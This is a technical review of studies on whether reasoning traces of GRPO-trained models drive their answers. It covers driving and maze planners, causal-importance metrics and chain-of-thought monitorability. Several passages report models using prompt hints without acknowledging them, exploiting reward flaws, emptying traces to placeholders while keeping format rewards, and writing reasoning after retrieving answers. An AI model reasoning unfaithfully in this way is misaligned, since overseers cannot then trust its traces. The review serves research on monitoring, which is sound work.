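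The researchers tested this more directly by editing the trace, as in the map example. For the version with all inputs, they replaced the driving decision in the trace with an incompatible one from another scenario. The model then wrote its plan and scored 92.4 and 92.2, almost the same as before. This is good evidence that the plan made little use of the stated decision. But the rest of the trace was unchanged, and moderate changes in the path may not affect the scores. The open-loop score, for example, counts a three-second plan as a miss only if it strays more than six metres from the human driver's path.

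### GRPO on driving models

Song and colleagues next tested whether GRPO would connect the plan to the reasoning, using 1,000 new examples and groups of eight rollouts. Their appendix lists three rewards, none of which depends on the content of the reasoning, although the main text describes the method as "rewarding the CoT process". Two measure errors in the predicted locations and velocities, and the third checks the output format. The weights were 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1 for the model that had already gone through SFT, and equal for the model that had not. These runs therefore used an outcome reward with a format bonus, much like DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

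| Version | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 92.6 | 92.4 | 2.2% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 92.3 | 91.7 | 2.5% |
| Before training | 31.5 | 37.0 | 9.9% |
| GRPO only | 77.8 | 84.5 | 6.2% |
| GRPO only, no motion or navigation data | 27.8 | 55.4 | 20.4% |

GRPO added nothing after SFT, but it greatly improved the untrained model when that model had the motion and navigation data. Song and colleagues write that GRPO made the model much worse without those data. Their claim holds for the open-loop score and for collisions, but the closed-loop score rose from 37.0 to 55.4.

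They then tested the model trained with SFT and GRPO by giving it slightly false motion data. Their probe adds a small sideways component to the car's stated velocity and measures how far the end of the plan moves. For example, at 10 metres per second, a setting of 0.1 adds a sideways velocity of 1 metre per second, which would move the car 3 metres to the side in three seconds. The probe divides the actual shift by this expected shift. Over 300 scenarios, the average ratio was 1.00 at a setting of 0.02 and 2.17 at 0.1, where the endpoint moved by an average of 5.89 metres. GPT-4o, a much larger model without this driving training, had a ratio of 1.35 at 0.1.

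Song and colleagues treat sensitivity to this change as a sign that the model is taking a shortcut, since the images still show the true situation. But a planner should use the car's velocity, and one that treats its instrument readings as accurate would be expected to have a ratio of 1. A ratio above 2 is harder to justify. The probe measures dependence on the motion data, though, and a plan could depend on both these data and the trace.

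A second version of the probe provides better evidence about the trace. The researchers mirrored the car's past sideways motion, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right, but kept its current state unchanged. This reversed the direction of the planned manoeuvre. In every sample they inspected, the trace still contained a correct argument for one direction while the plan went in the other.

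A separate GRPO experiment did reward the content of the trace, based on the share of relevant traffic lights, signs and nearby road users it mentioned. After training, the models mentioned more than 70% of these on average, but their ratios were still 1.99 with prior SFT and 1.61 without it. The reward made the traces more informative but did not require the plan to follow from them.

*LaViPlan* (Oh, 2025), a smaller study, left out the motion data from the start and trained a two-billion-parameter model to predict a car's path through roadworks from a single image. The GRPO reward combined path accuracy with correct formatting. Average path error, as a percentage of image size, was 3.6% on easy scenes and 4.8% on hard ones, compared with 4.5% and 5.7% for the same model trained only with SFT on the full dataset.

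In an automatic comparison, the share of traces that agreed with human descriptions of the scenes fell from 44.8% to 37.7%, while the share that contradicted them rose from 29.9% to 33.1%. Oh attributes this to a more concise style that focuses on hazards. Brevity could explain the drop in agreement, but it is a weaker explanation for the added contradictions. The study did not edit the traces, so it cannot show whether the better paths depended on them.

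### Whether the gains carry over to new domains

If GRPO taught a model to plan in general, the gains should extend to problems with unfamiliar rules. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (Belcamino, Attolino et al., 2026) tested this with the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL domain defines the available actions, what must be true before each action and what the action changes. A problem adds a starting state and a goal. A program called VAL can check whether a proposed plan is valid.

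Researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on ten planning-competition domains, including stacking blocks and transporting goods. After one pass of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model produced valid plans for 51.9% of new problems in those domains. They then applied GRPO, sampling three responses per problem. A valid plan earned 1, an executable plan that missed the goal earned 0.1, a plan with an impossible action earned −0.1, and other failures, such as syntax errors, earned 0. The rate of valid plans rose to 78.1%, close to the 82.9% that another version reached after three passes of SFT.

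No version of the model solved any problems in two domains absent from training, each with 250 problems. The plans had correct syntax and seldom broke an action's preconditions, but they looped or wandered without approaching the goal. Versions trained only with SFT failed in the same way, so the failure is not specific to GRPO. Belcamino and colleagues acknowledge that ten domains and one small model may not be enough for general planning ability to develop. The model wrote plans without a reasoning trace, so the experiment tests transfer to new domains, not whether traces are valid.

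The maze results show a similar limit. For the model with correct traces, GRPO on Wilson mazes raised accuracy on DFS mazes from 54.0% to 62.4%, but the model still solved no caves or scattered-wall mazes.

Large models can plan better than these failures suggest. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models 360 newly generated PDDL problems from eight domains. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best of three dedicated planning programs, limited to 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem, solved 234. When the researchers replaced every meaningful name with a random string, Gemini still solved 231. The dedicated programs needed far less computing power.

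In its traces, Gemini often recognised four of the eight domains despite the random names, so familiarity may have helped there. In the other four, it solved only seven fewer problems than with the original names. The comparison does not isolate the effect of GRPO or any other training method, and it covers only the plans.

### The case against reading traces as thinking

Corrêa and colleagues also read Gemini's traces to learn which strategies it used. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), from the group behind the maze study, argue in *Position* that such readings are unreliable. They accept that intermediate tokens improve performance, but they object to assuming that a person can read them as an account of how the model reached its answer. They urge researchers to stop describing the tokens as reasoning or thinking.

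They argue that outcome rewards favour outputs that end in a correct answer, whatever comes before it, so there is no reason to expect training to make the traces more valid. The maze experiments support this. The group found a similar pattern in question answering, where Llama and Qwen models trained on correct answers with incorrect traces outperformed models trained on correct traces.

Kambhampati and colleagues also dispute that a longer trace reflects more effort on a harder problem. On Wilson mazes, the length of the Wilson model's traces closely followed the length of the A* search, but this relationship disappeared on scattered-wall mazes. They also tested the model on 100 grids with no obstacles between start and goal, which A* solves almost immediately. The model solved only five and often kept generating text until it reached its length limit.

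Kambhampati and colleagues are concerned that, in practice, traces can lead people to trust answers without good reason. In another of the group's studies, people who could not check an answer themselves were more likely to accept it if they saw a trace or a summary of one, whether or not the answer was correct. Traces from DeepSeek-R1 were the most useful for training smaller models, but people rated them the least interpretable. The researchers conclude that trust should come from checking the solution, and that developers should be free to optimise intermediate tokens for accuracy even if this makes them unreadable.

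As an alternative, they suggest treating the trace as an addition to the prompt that the model has learned to write because it makes a correct answer more likely, whether or not it means anything to a person. They offer this as a speculative research direction. It would explain why swapped traces can help, but it does not rule out ordinary reasoning. In the map example, writing "7" and "5" also makes the correct route more likely, because the sums are correct.

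Kambhampati and colleagues add that no theory connects the meaning of the tokens to the solution, except that earlier tokens change the probabilities of later ones. The chain theorem of Ran-Milo and colleagues is a counterexample for one small transformer, whose steps have a definite meaning and determine the answer. Kambhampati and colleagues claim only that traces need not be meaningful. They also exempt from their criticism research into how the tokens help the model itself, such as attempts to score the causal importance of each step.

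### How far the small experiments reach

The maze models had no pretraining, whereas a language model has already learned how statements relate to conclusions before GRPO begins. Valmeekam and colleagues partly tested the effect of pretraining by fine-tuning the pretrained model Qwen3-8B on 50,000 Wilson mazes with A* traces written as English sentences. They used only SFT, not GRPO.

| Training data | Wilson | Kruskal | DFS | Caves | Scattered walls |
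|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 99.7% | 98.5% | 78.2% | 61.5% | 0.2% |
| Correct traces | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.3% | 53.4% | 6.0% |
| Swapped traces | 98.0% | 98.2% | 76.6% | 38.1% | 0.7% |

They consider these results largely consistent with those from the small models, because training on swapped traces raised accuracy on Wilson mazes from 1.3% to 98.0%. But training on paths alone did just as well. On DFS mazes, correct traces raised accuracy by 21 points over paths alone, while swapped traces slightly lowered it. The content of the trace therefore mattered for this pretrained model on DFS mazes, where traces helped most. Every correct plan the correct-trace model produced on those mazes also had a valid trace. On caves, accuracy was lower with correct traces than without them.

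The format of the traces also limits how far the maze results apply to reasoning in ordinary language. An A* trace has to record every cell and cost exactly, and the validator stops at the first error. A trace in English can skip routine steps or correct an earlier mistake, and a reader might still consider the argument sound. The low validity after GRPO may therefore overstate how bad the reasoning was. But strict checking cannot explain the success of the swapped traces, because those described the wrong maze throughout.

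The GRPO runs were short compared with the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which lasted thousands of steps. The maze runs stopped at checkpoint 140, and the driving runs used 1,000 examples. Longer training might lead a model to rely more on valid reasoning if doing so eventually produced better plans. There was no sign of this in the maze runs, where validity in the scattered-wall model was still falling at the last checkpoint.

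The driving results apply more narrowly because the data on the car's motion made reasoning almost unnecessary. To find out whether GRPO also leaves traces unused when the plan requires reasoning, researchers would have to edit the traces of a model that cannot plan well without them.

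## Measuring whether the model uses its reasoning

The model had little need for its trace in the driving task. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with GRPO on 40 tasks, rewarding only the final answer, and scored its traces before and after training. *Causal Importance of Reasoning* (CIR) measures how much the model's answer depends on the trace. *Sufficiency of Reasoning* (SR) measures whether a second model can work out an answer from the trace without seeing the question. CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17.

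### Cutting the trace short

Suppose a model has written a trace of T tokens and then the answer y. To compute CIR, researchers cut the trace after its first k tokens and make the model answer immediately. Let pₖ be the probability that it still gives y, and p_T the probability that it gives y after the whole trace. CIR compares the two at every possible cut and takes the average:

CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(pₖ, p_T), summed from k = 1 to T

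JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Here each distribution has only two outcomes, y and any other answer, so

JS(a, b) = H((a + b)/2) − (H(a) + H(b))/2, where H(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

With base-2 logarithms, JS is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and 1 when one is 0 and the other is 1.

Suppose two models write the same correct trace for the map problem and answer A, C, D. One tends to choose the route through B, which is nearer to A, until it has worked out both totals. The other identifies the shorter route before it starts writing. The table uses only four cuts for simplicity.

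| Share of trace kept | Model that needs the sums: probability of A, C, D | JS | Model that has already decided: probability of A, C, D | JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.10 | 0.531 | 0.85 | 0.004 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.531 | 0.88 | 0.001 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.147 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| CIR (average) | | 0.30 | | 0.001 |

A reader could not tell the two traces apart, but their CIR scores are very different.

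### Reading the trace without the question

To compute SR, a program first deletes any exact copy of the answer from the trace, which leaves a cleaned trace t′. A second model then follows t′ to an answer twice, once with the question q and once without it. If ŷ stands for the answer it gives,

SR = 1 if ŷ(q, t′) = ŷ(t′), and 0 otherwise

The score for a task is the average over its problems. Yu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the second model. In the map example, a trace that gives 7 km for the route through B and 5 km for the route through C lets the second model find the answer without the map. A trace that says only "I will compare the routes and choose the shortest" doesn't give the second model the distances it needs, so its SR would normally be 0.

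A trace can be clear to a reader even if the model didn't use it, which would give a high SR and a low CIR. The reverse is possible if the model relies on notes that readers can't understand.

### Forty tasks with an outcome reward

Yu and colleagues took their tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of programs that generate problems and check the answers. The tasks included rotating matrices, small sudokus, ciphers, geometry and sorting words. They chose tasks that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct sometimes solved before training, and preferred tasks with many possible answers over yes-or-no questions. For each task, they trained the model on 20,000 problems, with eight responses per problem and up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning.

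| | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which the score fell | 19 of 40 | 17 of 40 |
| Correlation between initial and final scores | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Correlation between change in score and gain in accuracy | 0.17 (not significant) | 0.57 |

The correlations compare how tasks rank on one quantity with how they rank on the other. Traces tended to matter after training on the same tasks where they had mattered before. At the end, 18 tasks had a CIR below 0.1. The experiment shows that higher accuracy is poor evidence of a stronger link between trace and answer. It does not show that outcome rewards generally weaken that link, because the scores measuring it did not fall on about half of the tasks.

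CIR and SR both increased reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. SR fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains.

The traces illustrate the difference. On geometry problems, the trained model wrote out slopes, equations of lines and their intersection. On matrix problems, it listed the required operations but never wrote down an intermediate matrix, although its accuracy had improved. Its sudoku traces only restated the rules. The model may have been able to do without a trace on matrix and sudoku problems partly because their answers take many tokens to write, which lets it work out each entry while writing the answer.

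### Training the model to answer directly

A low CIR could mean that the model doesn't use a helpful trace or that the task doesn't require one. To find out which, Yu and colleagues trained the same model again on the same tasks, but with a prompt that made it answer without reasoning.

On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the version that answered directly did 5 percentage points better on average. On the other tasks, it did 18 points worse. The model therefore seems to have learned the tasks with low CIR and SR without help from its traces, which is consistent with what CIR indicated.

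This control has the advantage of leaving the finished trace intact. But it compares two separately trained models, and the one that reasons might still use its trace for a task that the other has learned to solve directly. Its results also cannot be generalized to harder versions of the same tasks, which may require written steps, as in the chain theorem of Ran-Milo and colleagues.

### Other models and competition mathematics

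Yu and colleagues repeated the training with three other models. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, most tasks ended with low CIR and SR. Geometry was one of the 3B model's successes, but it failed with this smaller model. Over training, the smaller model's trace changed from an explanation that the orthocentre of a triangle is the point where its altitudes meet to an instruction to use the orthocentre formula. With Qwen2.5-7B, SR generally rose, but CIR stayed close to zero on some tasks.

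The correlations with accuracy gains also changed with model size. In the 1.5B model, the correlations were significant for both CIR (0.59) and SR (0.45). In the 7B model, neither was significant (0.22 for CIR and 0.17 for SR). The pattern in the 3B model, where SR followed accuracy but CIR did not, therefore does not hold across model sizes.

Llama-3.2-3B had the clearest case of an unused trace. After training, its whole trace on futoshiki, a number puzzle with inequality signs, was "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from the prompt. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar collapse, in which a model trained with DAPO stopped writing any reasoning partway through training but kept receiving the reward for correct formatting.

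Results were better on mathematics. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, GRPO raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51, and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Yu and colleagues suggest that the model needed better intermediate reasoning to solve these problems. Accuracy rose by 45 points, so a 50-point gain is not strictly necessary for the two scores to improve.

Their example of a clearer trace after this training shows that high CIR and SR don't guarantee valid reasoning. The problem asks for the area of the region where y is at least |x| and at most 3 − |x|, which is a square with diagonals of length 3 and area 4.5. The trace instead describes a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), and calculates ½ × 6 × 1.5 = 4.5. The reasoning is false, but a second model could still follow that calculation to the right answer without seeing the question, and the first model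 may well have relied on it.

### What the two scores can miss

During training, the model always answers after a complete trace. When CIR cuts the trace off mid-sentence, the model's answer may change because the input is unfamiliar. *CRoS* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds that cutting a trace removes information as well as reasoning, so a high score may only show that the model is sensitive to missing information.

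The *CRoS* score instead shuffles the lines of the trace and keeps their content. It is the average log-probability per token of the original answer after the original trace, minus the same quantity averaged over several shuffled versions. This removes one ambiguity but adds another, because the two sums on the map are equally useful in either order, and shuffling them could have no effect even on a model that needs both. The information that cutting removes is also often what the model uses, such as the total for a route. *CRoS* calculates the probabilities with a frozen copy of the model from before training, so its score does not directly measure what the trained model does.

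CIR also depends on where in the trace the model settles on its answer. If a model works out the answer in the first tenth of a trace and spends the rest checking it, CIR is at most about 0.1, even if the model could not have answered without that first tenth. Long traces often follow this pattern. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured the probability of the answer after each step in several families of reasoning models. The models typically switched from tentative guesses to a stable answer well before the end of the trace, often in a single step. Stopping there shortened traces by up to 55% with little effect on performance.

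Yu and colleagues interpret CIR scores near zero as a sign that the model had decided before it began to write. On many of their tasks the traces were short and vague, and for those tasks the direct-answer control supports this interpretation. But the score alone cannot distinguish a decision made before the trace from one made early in it. A low CIR is therefore weaker evidence that a long trace went unused than that a short, vague one did.

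CIR also depends on the number of plausible answers. If a question has two equally likely answers, a model that relies completely on its trace starts at a probability of 0.5 and can reach at most 1. JS(0.5, 1) is 0.31, so its CIR cannot exceed 0.31. On a question with thousands of possible answers, the same reliance could produce a CIR near 1. Scores from different tasks are therefore not directly comparable, which is one reason to look at changes within each task.

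Experiments with known shortcuts suggest that cutting traces short can reveal when a model is using one. TRACE, a measure similar to CIR, uses early cuts to identify models that exploit a flaw in the reward. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) trained models with GRPO on problems that contained a hidden hint. TRACE became better at detecting use of the hint as the models came to depend on it, while a model that only read the traces continued to struggle to detect it. Detection was harder early on, when the models had begun to use the hint but did not yet fully rely on it.

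Yu and colleagues acknowledge that SR is more lenient than its name suggests. A trace needs only enough information for a capable reader to reach an answer, so it can score 1 with important steps missing. Copying the question into the trace also helps the score, because the second model then no longer needs to see the question separately. Taken literally, the formula would also give 1 if the second model found no answer either time. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4.1-mini gave almost the same changes in SR, with a correlation of 0.97. However, both models come from OpenAI, and their agreement does not rule out missing steps in the traces.

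Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, set a higher standard, *coverage*, which requires the trace to contain all the reasoning a person would need to produce the answer. A language model scores coverage separately from legibility, which is how easily a person can follow the text. It gave several leading models high marks for both on difficult benchmarks, but these marks do not show whether the models used their traces.

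### When reinforcement learning strengthens the link

Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, reach a more favourable conclusion about outcome rewards, although they also applied GRPO to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They trained it on mathematics problems, then measured its accuracy when they replaced the trace with random reasoning and when they kept the trace but added a wrong suggestion to the prompt, such as "I think the answer is 12". They call a task's causal structure ideal if replacing the trace significantly affects accuracy and adding the suggestion does not. After 2,000 training steps, four of the six tasks had an ideal structure, up from one.

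The table gives the size of each effect before and after GRPO, as a percentage of the accuracy the model could have lost. ProofWriter, FOLIO and LogiQA are tests of logical reasoning.

| Task | Effect of replacing the trace | Effect of the wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 69.3% → 93.8% | 7.2% → 20.4% |
| Multiplication | 72.3% → 72.4% | 6.3% → 9.0% |
| MATH-500 | 90.2% → 72.9% | 13.1% → 0% |
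| ProofWriter | 49.9% → 39.2% | 11.2% → 1.5% |
| FOLIO | 58.1% → 46.0% | 3.8% → 0% |
| LogiQA | 27.3% → 27.7% | 3.1% → 1.9% |
| Average | 61.2% → 58.7% | 7.5% → 5.5% |

On average, the trace had slightly less influence on the answer after training. The count of ideal structures rose because wrong suggestions stopped having a significant effect on three more tasks. That makes the model more robust, but it does not mean it relies more on its trace. The count also depends on the number of test problems. Before training, a 3.1% effect was significant on LogiQA's 600 problems, while a 3.8% effect was not significant on FOLIO's 204.

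The results for Qwen2.5-3B-Base, the version without instruction tuning, are better evidence that GRPO can strengthen the link between reasoning and answer. Averaged over the same six tasks, the effect of replacing the trace rose from 41% to 68% in the first 600 steps and was 65% after 2,000. Much of the increase came from addition, where the effect rose from 5% to 98%. The instruction-tuned version started with an average effect of 61%, which left less room for an increase. GRPO's apparent effect can therefore depend on the starting model.

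*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) also finds a stronger link between reasoning and answer after reinforcement learning. Its models write their reasoning as a graph of calculations that a program can run. Across four models, editing the graph changed the answer more reliably after GRPO than after supervised fine-tuning alone, except on GSM8k+, a set of math word problems, where the strictest version of the measure was zero for every model. Making each step explicit may encourage a model to use its reasoning, but doesn't ensure that it will.

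### Following a trace and needing one

Replacing a model's reasoning trace and removing it can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the model uses it. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Of Chains and Gains* with models that look at an image, write an assessment and then rate the image's quality. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL with GRPO, rewarding only agreement with human ratings. They then gave each model either the trace it had written for a different image or meaningless filler of the same length.

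The table gives the correlation between the models' ratings and human ratings. The models learned from the training split of the same image collection, and the reward here was for ratings close to human ratings.

| Model | Own trace | Other image's trace, compared with ratings of the image shown | Other image's trace, compared with ratings of the other image | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B before GRPO | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
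| 7B after GRPO | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| 32B before GRPO | 0.58 | −0.04 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| 32B after GRPO | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.81 |

Before training, both models followed the wrong trace almost completely and ignored the image. They did just as well with filler as with their own traces, so they did not need a trace, even though they followed one when they had it. After training, the 7B model relied mostly on the image, but the wrong trace still considerably influenced the 32B model.

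The traces also became more informative. When the untrained 7B model received the trained model's traces for the same images, its correlation rose from 0.60 to 0.88. But the trained 7B model's correlation was 0.88 even with the untrained model's traces, almost as high as with its own. The trained 32B model's correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.66 in the same test, so it made more use of its better traces than the 7B model did.

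Given these results, a large drop in accuracy in Fu and colleagues' experiments does not prove that the model needed its trace, because random reasoning can mislead a model that would have answered correctly without one. CIR comes closer to testing whether the model needs its trace, since it removes text without adding anything false.

### Whether the trace reveals what changed the answer

Other studies test whether a trace reveals what influenced the answer. Researchers add a hint to the prompt, find the cases where it changes the answer, and check whether the trace mentions the hint. The best-known example is *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic. Its main finding, as summarised by Jia and Mu (2026) in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, is that reasoning models acknowledge relying on hints less than 20% of the time.

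This test measures a different property from CIR. A model might rely on every sum in its trace without mentioning that a hint led it to choose those sums. Its trace would be causally important but would give an incomplete account of the answer. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, notes that a trace can strongly influence the answer without being faithful, and vice versa.

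*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) expanded this kind of test into a broader set of evaluations. *Monitorability* is how well an observer that reads the trace can detect a property of the model's behaviour, such as use of a hint. The paper measures it with g-mean², which is the share of cases with the property that the observer detects multiplied by the share of cases without it that the observer correctly clears. An observer that detects 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags every case scores 0.

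Chance could inflate such scores, because random variation between samples may make a hint appear to matter on a problem when it doesn't. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which applies these evaluations to a new model, describes a safeguard that uses one set of samples to identify the problems where the hint has an effect and a separate set to calculate the score.

According to Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, both of the 2025 studies found that monitorability often improves early in reinforcement learning, then levels off or declines. Xiong and colleagues investigated this pattern by training Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with GRPO for 800 steps on different kinds of data. These were the average changes in g-mean² on science, programming and general-knowledge tests:

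| Training data | Best gain in first 300 steps | Further change by best later result |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |
| Programming | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Following instructions | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All four | +0.15 | +0.09 |

The early figures tend to be somewhat too high because each is the best of several noisy results from the first 300 steps. Still, the differences between rows suggest that the training data matter. Better task performance did not consistently come with better monitorability, and for some combinations of model and test, one improved while the other got worse.

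Xiong and colleagues then investigated the reason for the improvement. Monitorability rose as the models paid more attention to the prompt, both while reasoning and while answering. It tended to fall as they paid more attention to the trace while answering. A model may become more likely to mention a hint because it reads the prompt more closely, without relying more on its written reasoning. Attention is only indirect evidence of this, and another of their tests suggests the opposite. When they changed the conclusion of a trace and checked whether the answer changed with it, the results agreed closely with monitorability for Qwen3-4B, though less consistently for the smaller model.

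### How difficulty changes the result

Jia and Mu offer an explanation for some of the disagreement between studies. They took traces that ended in a correct answer, inserted an error into one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. They counted the error as having spread if the model ended with a wrong answer.

| Test | Gemma-2-9B's normal accuracy | Inserted errors that spread |
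|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school-level word problems | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU, knowledge questions | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard, difficult reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The model depended more on its written reasoning in tests that were harder for it. The type of error explains little of this difference, because the same kind of error, a changed number or operation, carried through to the answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K but 64.5% on multi-step arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard. Some of the wrong answers on harder problems may be mistakes the model would have made anyway. However, continuations that ended in a wrong answer also repeated more of the inserted text than those that ignored the error, which suggests that the error influenced many of them.

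A correct answer could mean that the model ignored the trace or that it corrected the error in it. Jia and Mu used a language model to separate these cases, but the share it classified as ignoring the trace ranged from 4% to 89% depending on its instructions. Their main results therefore rely only on whether the final answer was wrong.

They repeated the test with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, found that fewer errors spread, and attributed this to reinforcement learning. But that model learned by supervised fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. A model that has learned to check its work may also be less affected by an inserted error precisely because it reads its trace carefully.

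The results of Yu and colleagues also fit an explanation based on task difficulty. Their model gained little from a trace on tasks it could learn to answer directly, while CIR more than doubled on hard mathematics. Difficulty also helps explain why two models can differ on the same task, since one model may need written steps for a problem that is easy for the other.

Like an easy problem, one that looks hard may require no reasoning if the model has seen it before. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) tested a model whose reinforcement learning used problems that overlapped with its earlier training. In about half of the cases, the tests indicated that the model had retrieved the answer first and then written reasoning to support it.

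A hard problem can make a model depend on its written steps, but it can also give the model more reason to use a hint without acknowledging it. Xiong and colleagues found lower monitorability on harder tests, and they suspect that models use hints without saying so because they cannot derive the answer themselves. They also found that training on hard problems produced smaller gains, with an average g-mean² of 0.21, compared with 0.39 for easy problems.

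## What a few annotated traces add

On matrix and sudoku puzzles, the model that Yu and colleagues trained with GRPO gave more correct answers while its traces shrank to vague plans. These tasks may not need written steps, or the model may have written useful traces too rarely for GRPO to reinforce them. SFT on a few worked traces can help distinguish between these explanations, because it makes such traces more common before GRPO begins.

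### From one rollout in a thousand to one in ten

Suppose a model solves a type of problem only when it writes down the result of each operation, and it does this in 1 of every 1,000 rollouts. The chance that a group of eight contains at least one such rollout is 1 − 0.999⁸, or 0.8%. In every other group, all eight rollouts fail, so the model learns from only about eight of every 1,000 groups.

If SFT on a few examples raises the frequency to 1 in 10, the chance becomes 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, so about 570 of 1,000 groups produce an update. σ, which scales each update, rises from an average of about 0.0026 across all groups to 0.21, so the push towards the useful structure becomes about 80 times as strong.

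SFT can make this jump because it raises the logit of each token in an example in proportion to 1 − π(a | h), which is almost 1 when the token is rare. The average push from an outcome reward is π(a | h) × A(h, a), which cannot exceed 0.001 for a token with a probability of 0.001. SFT therefore has the most effect on steps that GRPO can hardly reinforce. But it reinforces every token in the example, whether or not the token helps. GRPO can then strengthen the useful parts and weaken the harmful ones, because the model now samples both.

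Several projects have needed SFT first for this reason. *Wan-R1* (2026) used a variant of GRPO to train a video model to solve mazes, and found that reinforcement learning alone gave poor results because the original model almost never produced an exact solution. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) similarly found that base models could not backtrack usefully. Traces that returned to a promising earlier point were easier for the model to learn than traces that joined arbitrary wrong solutions to a correct one.

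### From no traces to 512

Yu and colleagues tested the idea on eight tasks where both CIR (how much the answer depends on the trace) and SR (whether another model can reach the answer from the trace alone) had ended near zero. The tasks were three kinds of matrix puzzle, bit counting, bitwise arithmetic, small sudokus, futoshiki, and tsumego (problems from the board game Go).

They asked o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, to solve problems step by step as if teaching a student. They then fine-tuned the smaller model on 2, 8, 64 or 512 of these traces. The training text left out the separate final answer, since the aim was to teach a way of approaching the task. GRPO followed with the same settings as before. These were the approximate results at the end:

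| Traces used for SFT | CIR | SR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 | 30% |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 | no separate figure |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 50–63% |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 50–63% |

The first few traces made the most difference to SR. CIR levelled off at 64 traces, while SR gained about 0.1 more between 64 and 512. Accuracy also tended to be higher with more traces. Without traces, accuracy rose quickly and then stalled, while models with larger sets kept improving for longer.

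During GRPO, both scores kept rising in the fine-tuned models but fell in the models without SFT, although the reward ignored the trace in both cases. On the matrix task, the model fine-tuned on 64 traces copied out the starting matrix and wrote a new one after each operation, which the model trained with GRPO alone did not do. Qwen2.5-1.5B also had higher CIR and SR after SFT on 8 or 64 traces than after GRPO alone.

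In the direct-answer control, answering without a trace had worked slightly better on tasks with low CIR and SR. This showed that the traces GRPO produced were of little use, but it did not rule out useful traces. With better traces to start from, accuracy on these eight tasks was at least 20 percentage points higher.

Some of the rise in scores may be a selection effect. Yu and colleagues chose tasks with unusually low scores, and repeating the same training would probably have produced slightly higher scores by chance. This is unlikely to explain most of the rise, because SR increased from under 0.1 to 0.75 and was higher with larger sets of traces.

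### Strategy, format or knowledge

A trace from o3-mini can teach a strategy, such as updating the matrix after every operation, and a format, such as numbered steps with each value written out. It may also contain knowledge that the smaller model lacks, such as which moves work in a Go problem. Yu and colleagues write that the traces supply both strategy and formatting cues, but their experiment does not separate the two.

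Format probably explains part of the rise in SR. o3-mini's prompt required reasoning that a verifier could follow to the same answer, which is almost exactly what SR measures. Copying the starting matrix into the trace also raises SR. Two traces can teach a model little about a task, so the early gain in SR looks more like a habit of writing things out than new knowledge. Format alone is a less convincing explanation for the higher accuracy.

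Changing the traces while keeping their number the same would help to separate these explanations:

| Traces used for SFT | What a gain would suggest |
|---|---|
| Expert traces paired with the wrong problems | Format or style is enough |
| Expert traces with wrong calculations | The steps help even when their results are false |
| The model's own rare successes | The model needs no outside knowledge |
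| Expert traces from a different task | A general habit of writing steps carries over |

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, ran some of these controls on eight ReasoningGym tasks. For each task, they trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with reinforcement learning alone and collected its traces on new problems. They then fine-tuned the original model on either the correct or the incorrect traces and repeated the reinforcement learning.

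Correct traces improved the final result on nearly all tasks, and incorrect ones helped on some. Cai and colleagues conclude that a model can benefit from correctly formatted traces even when their content is wrong. But the traces came from copies that had already learned the task, so even the incorrect ones may have contained useful strategies. The method also failed completely on sudoku, because the model never produced a correct trace to learn from. Its reward during reinforcement learning stayed at 0.1, the reward for a correctly formatted wrong answer.

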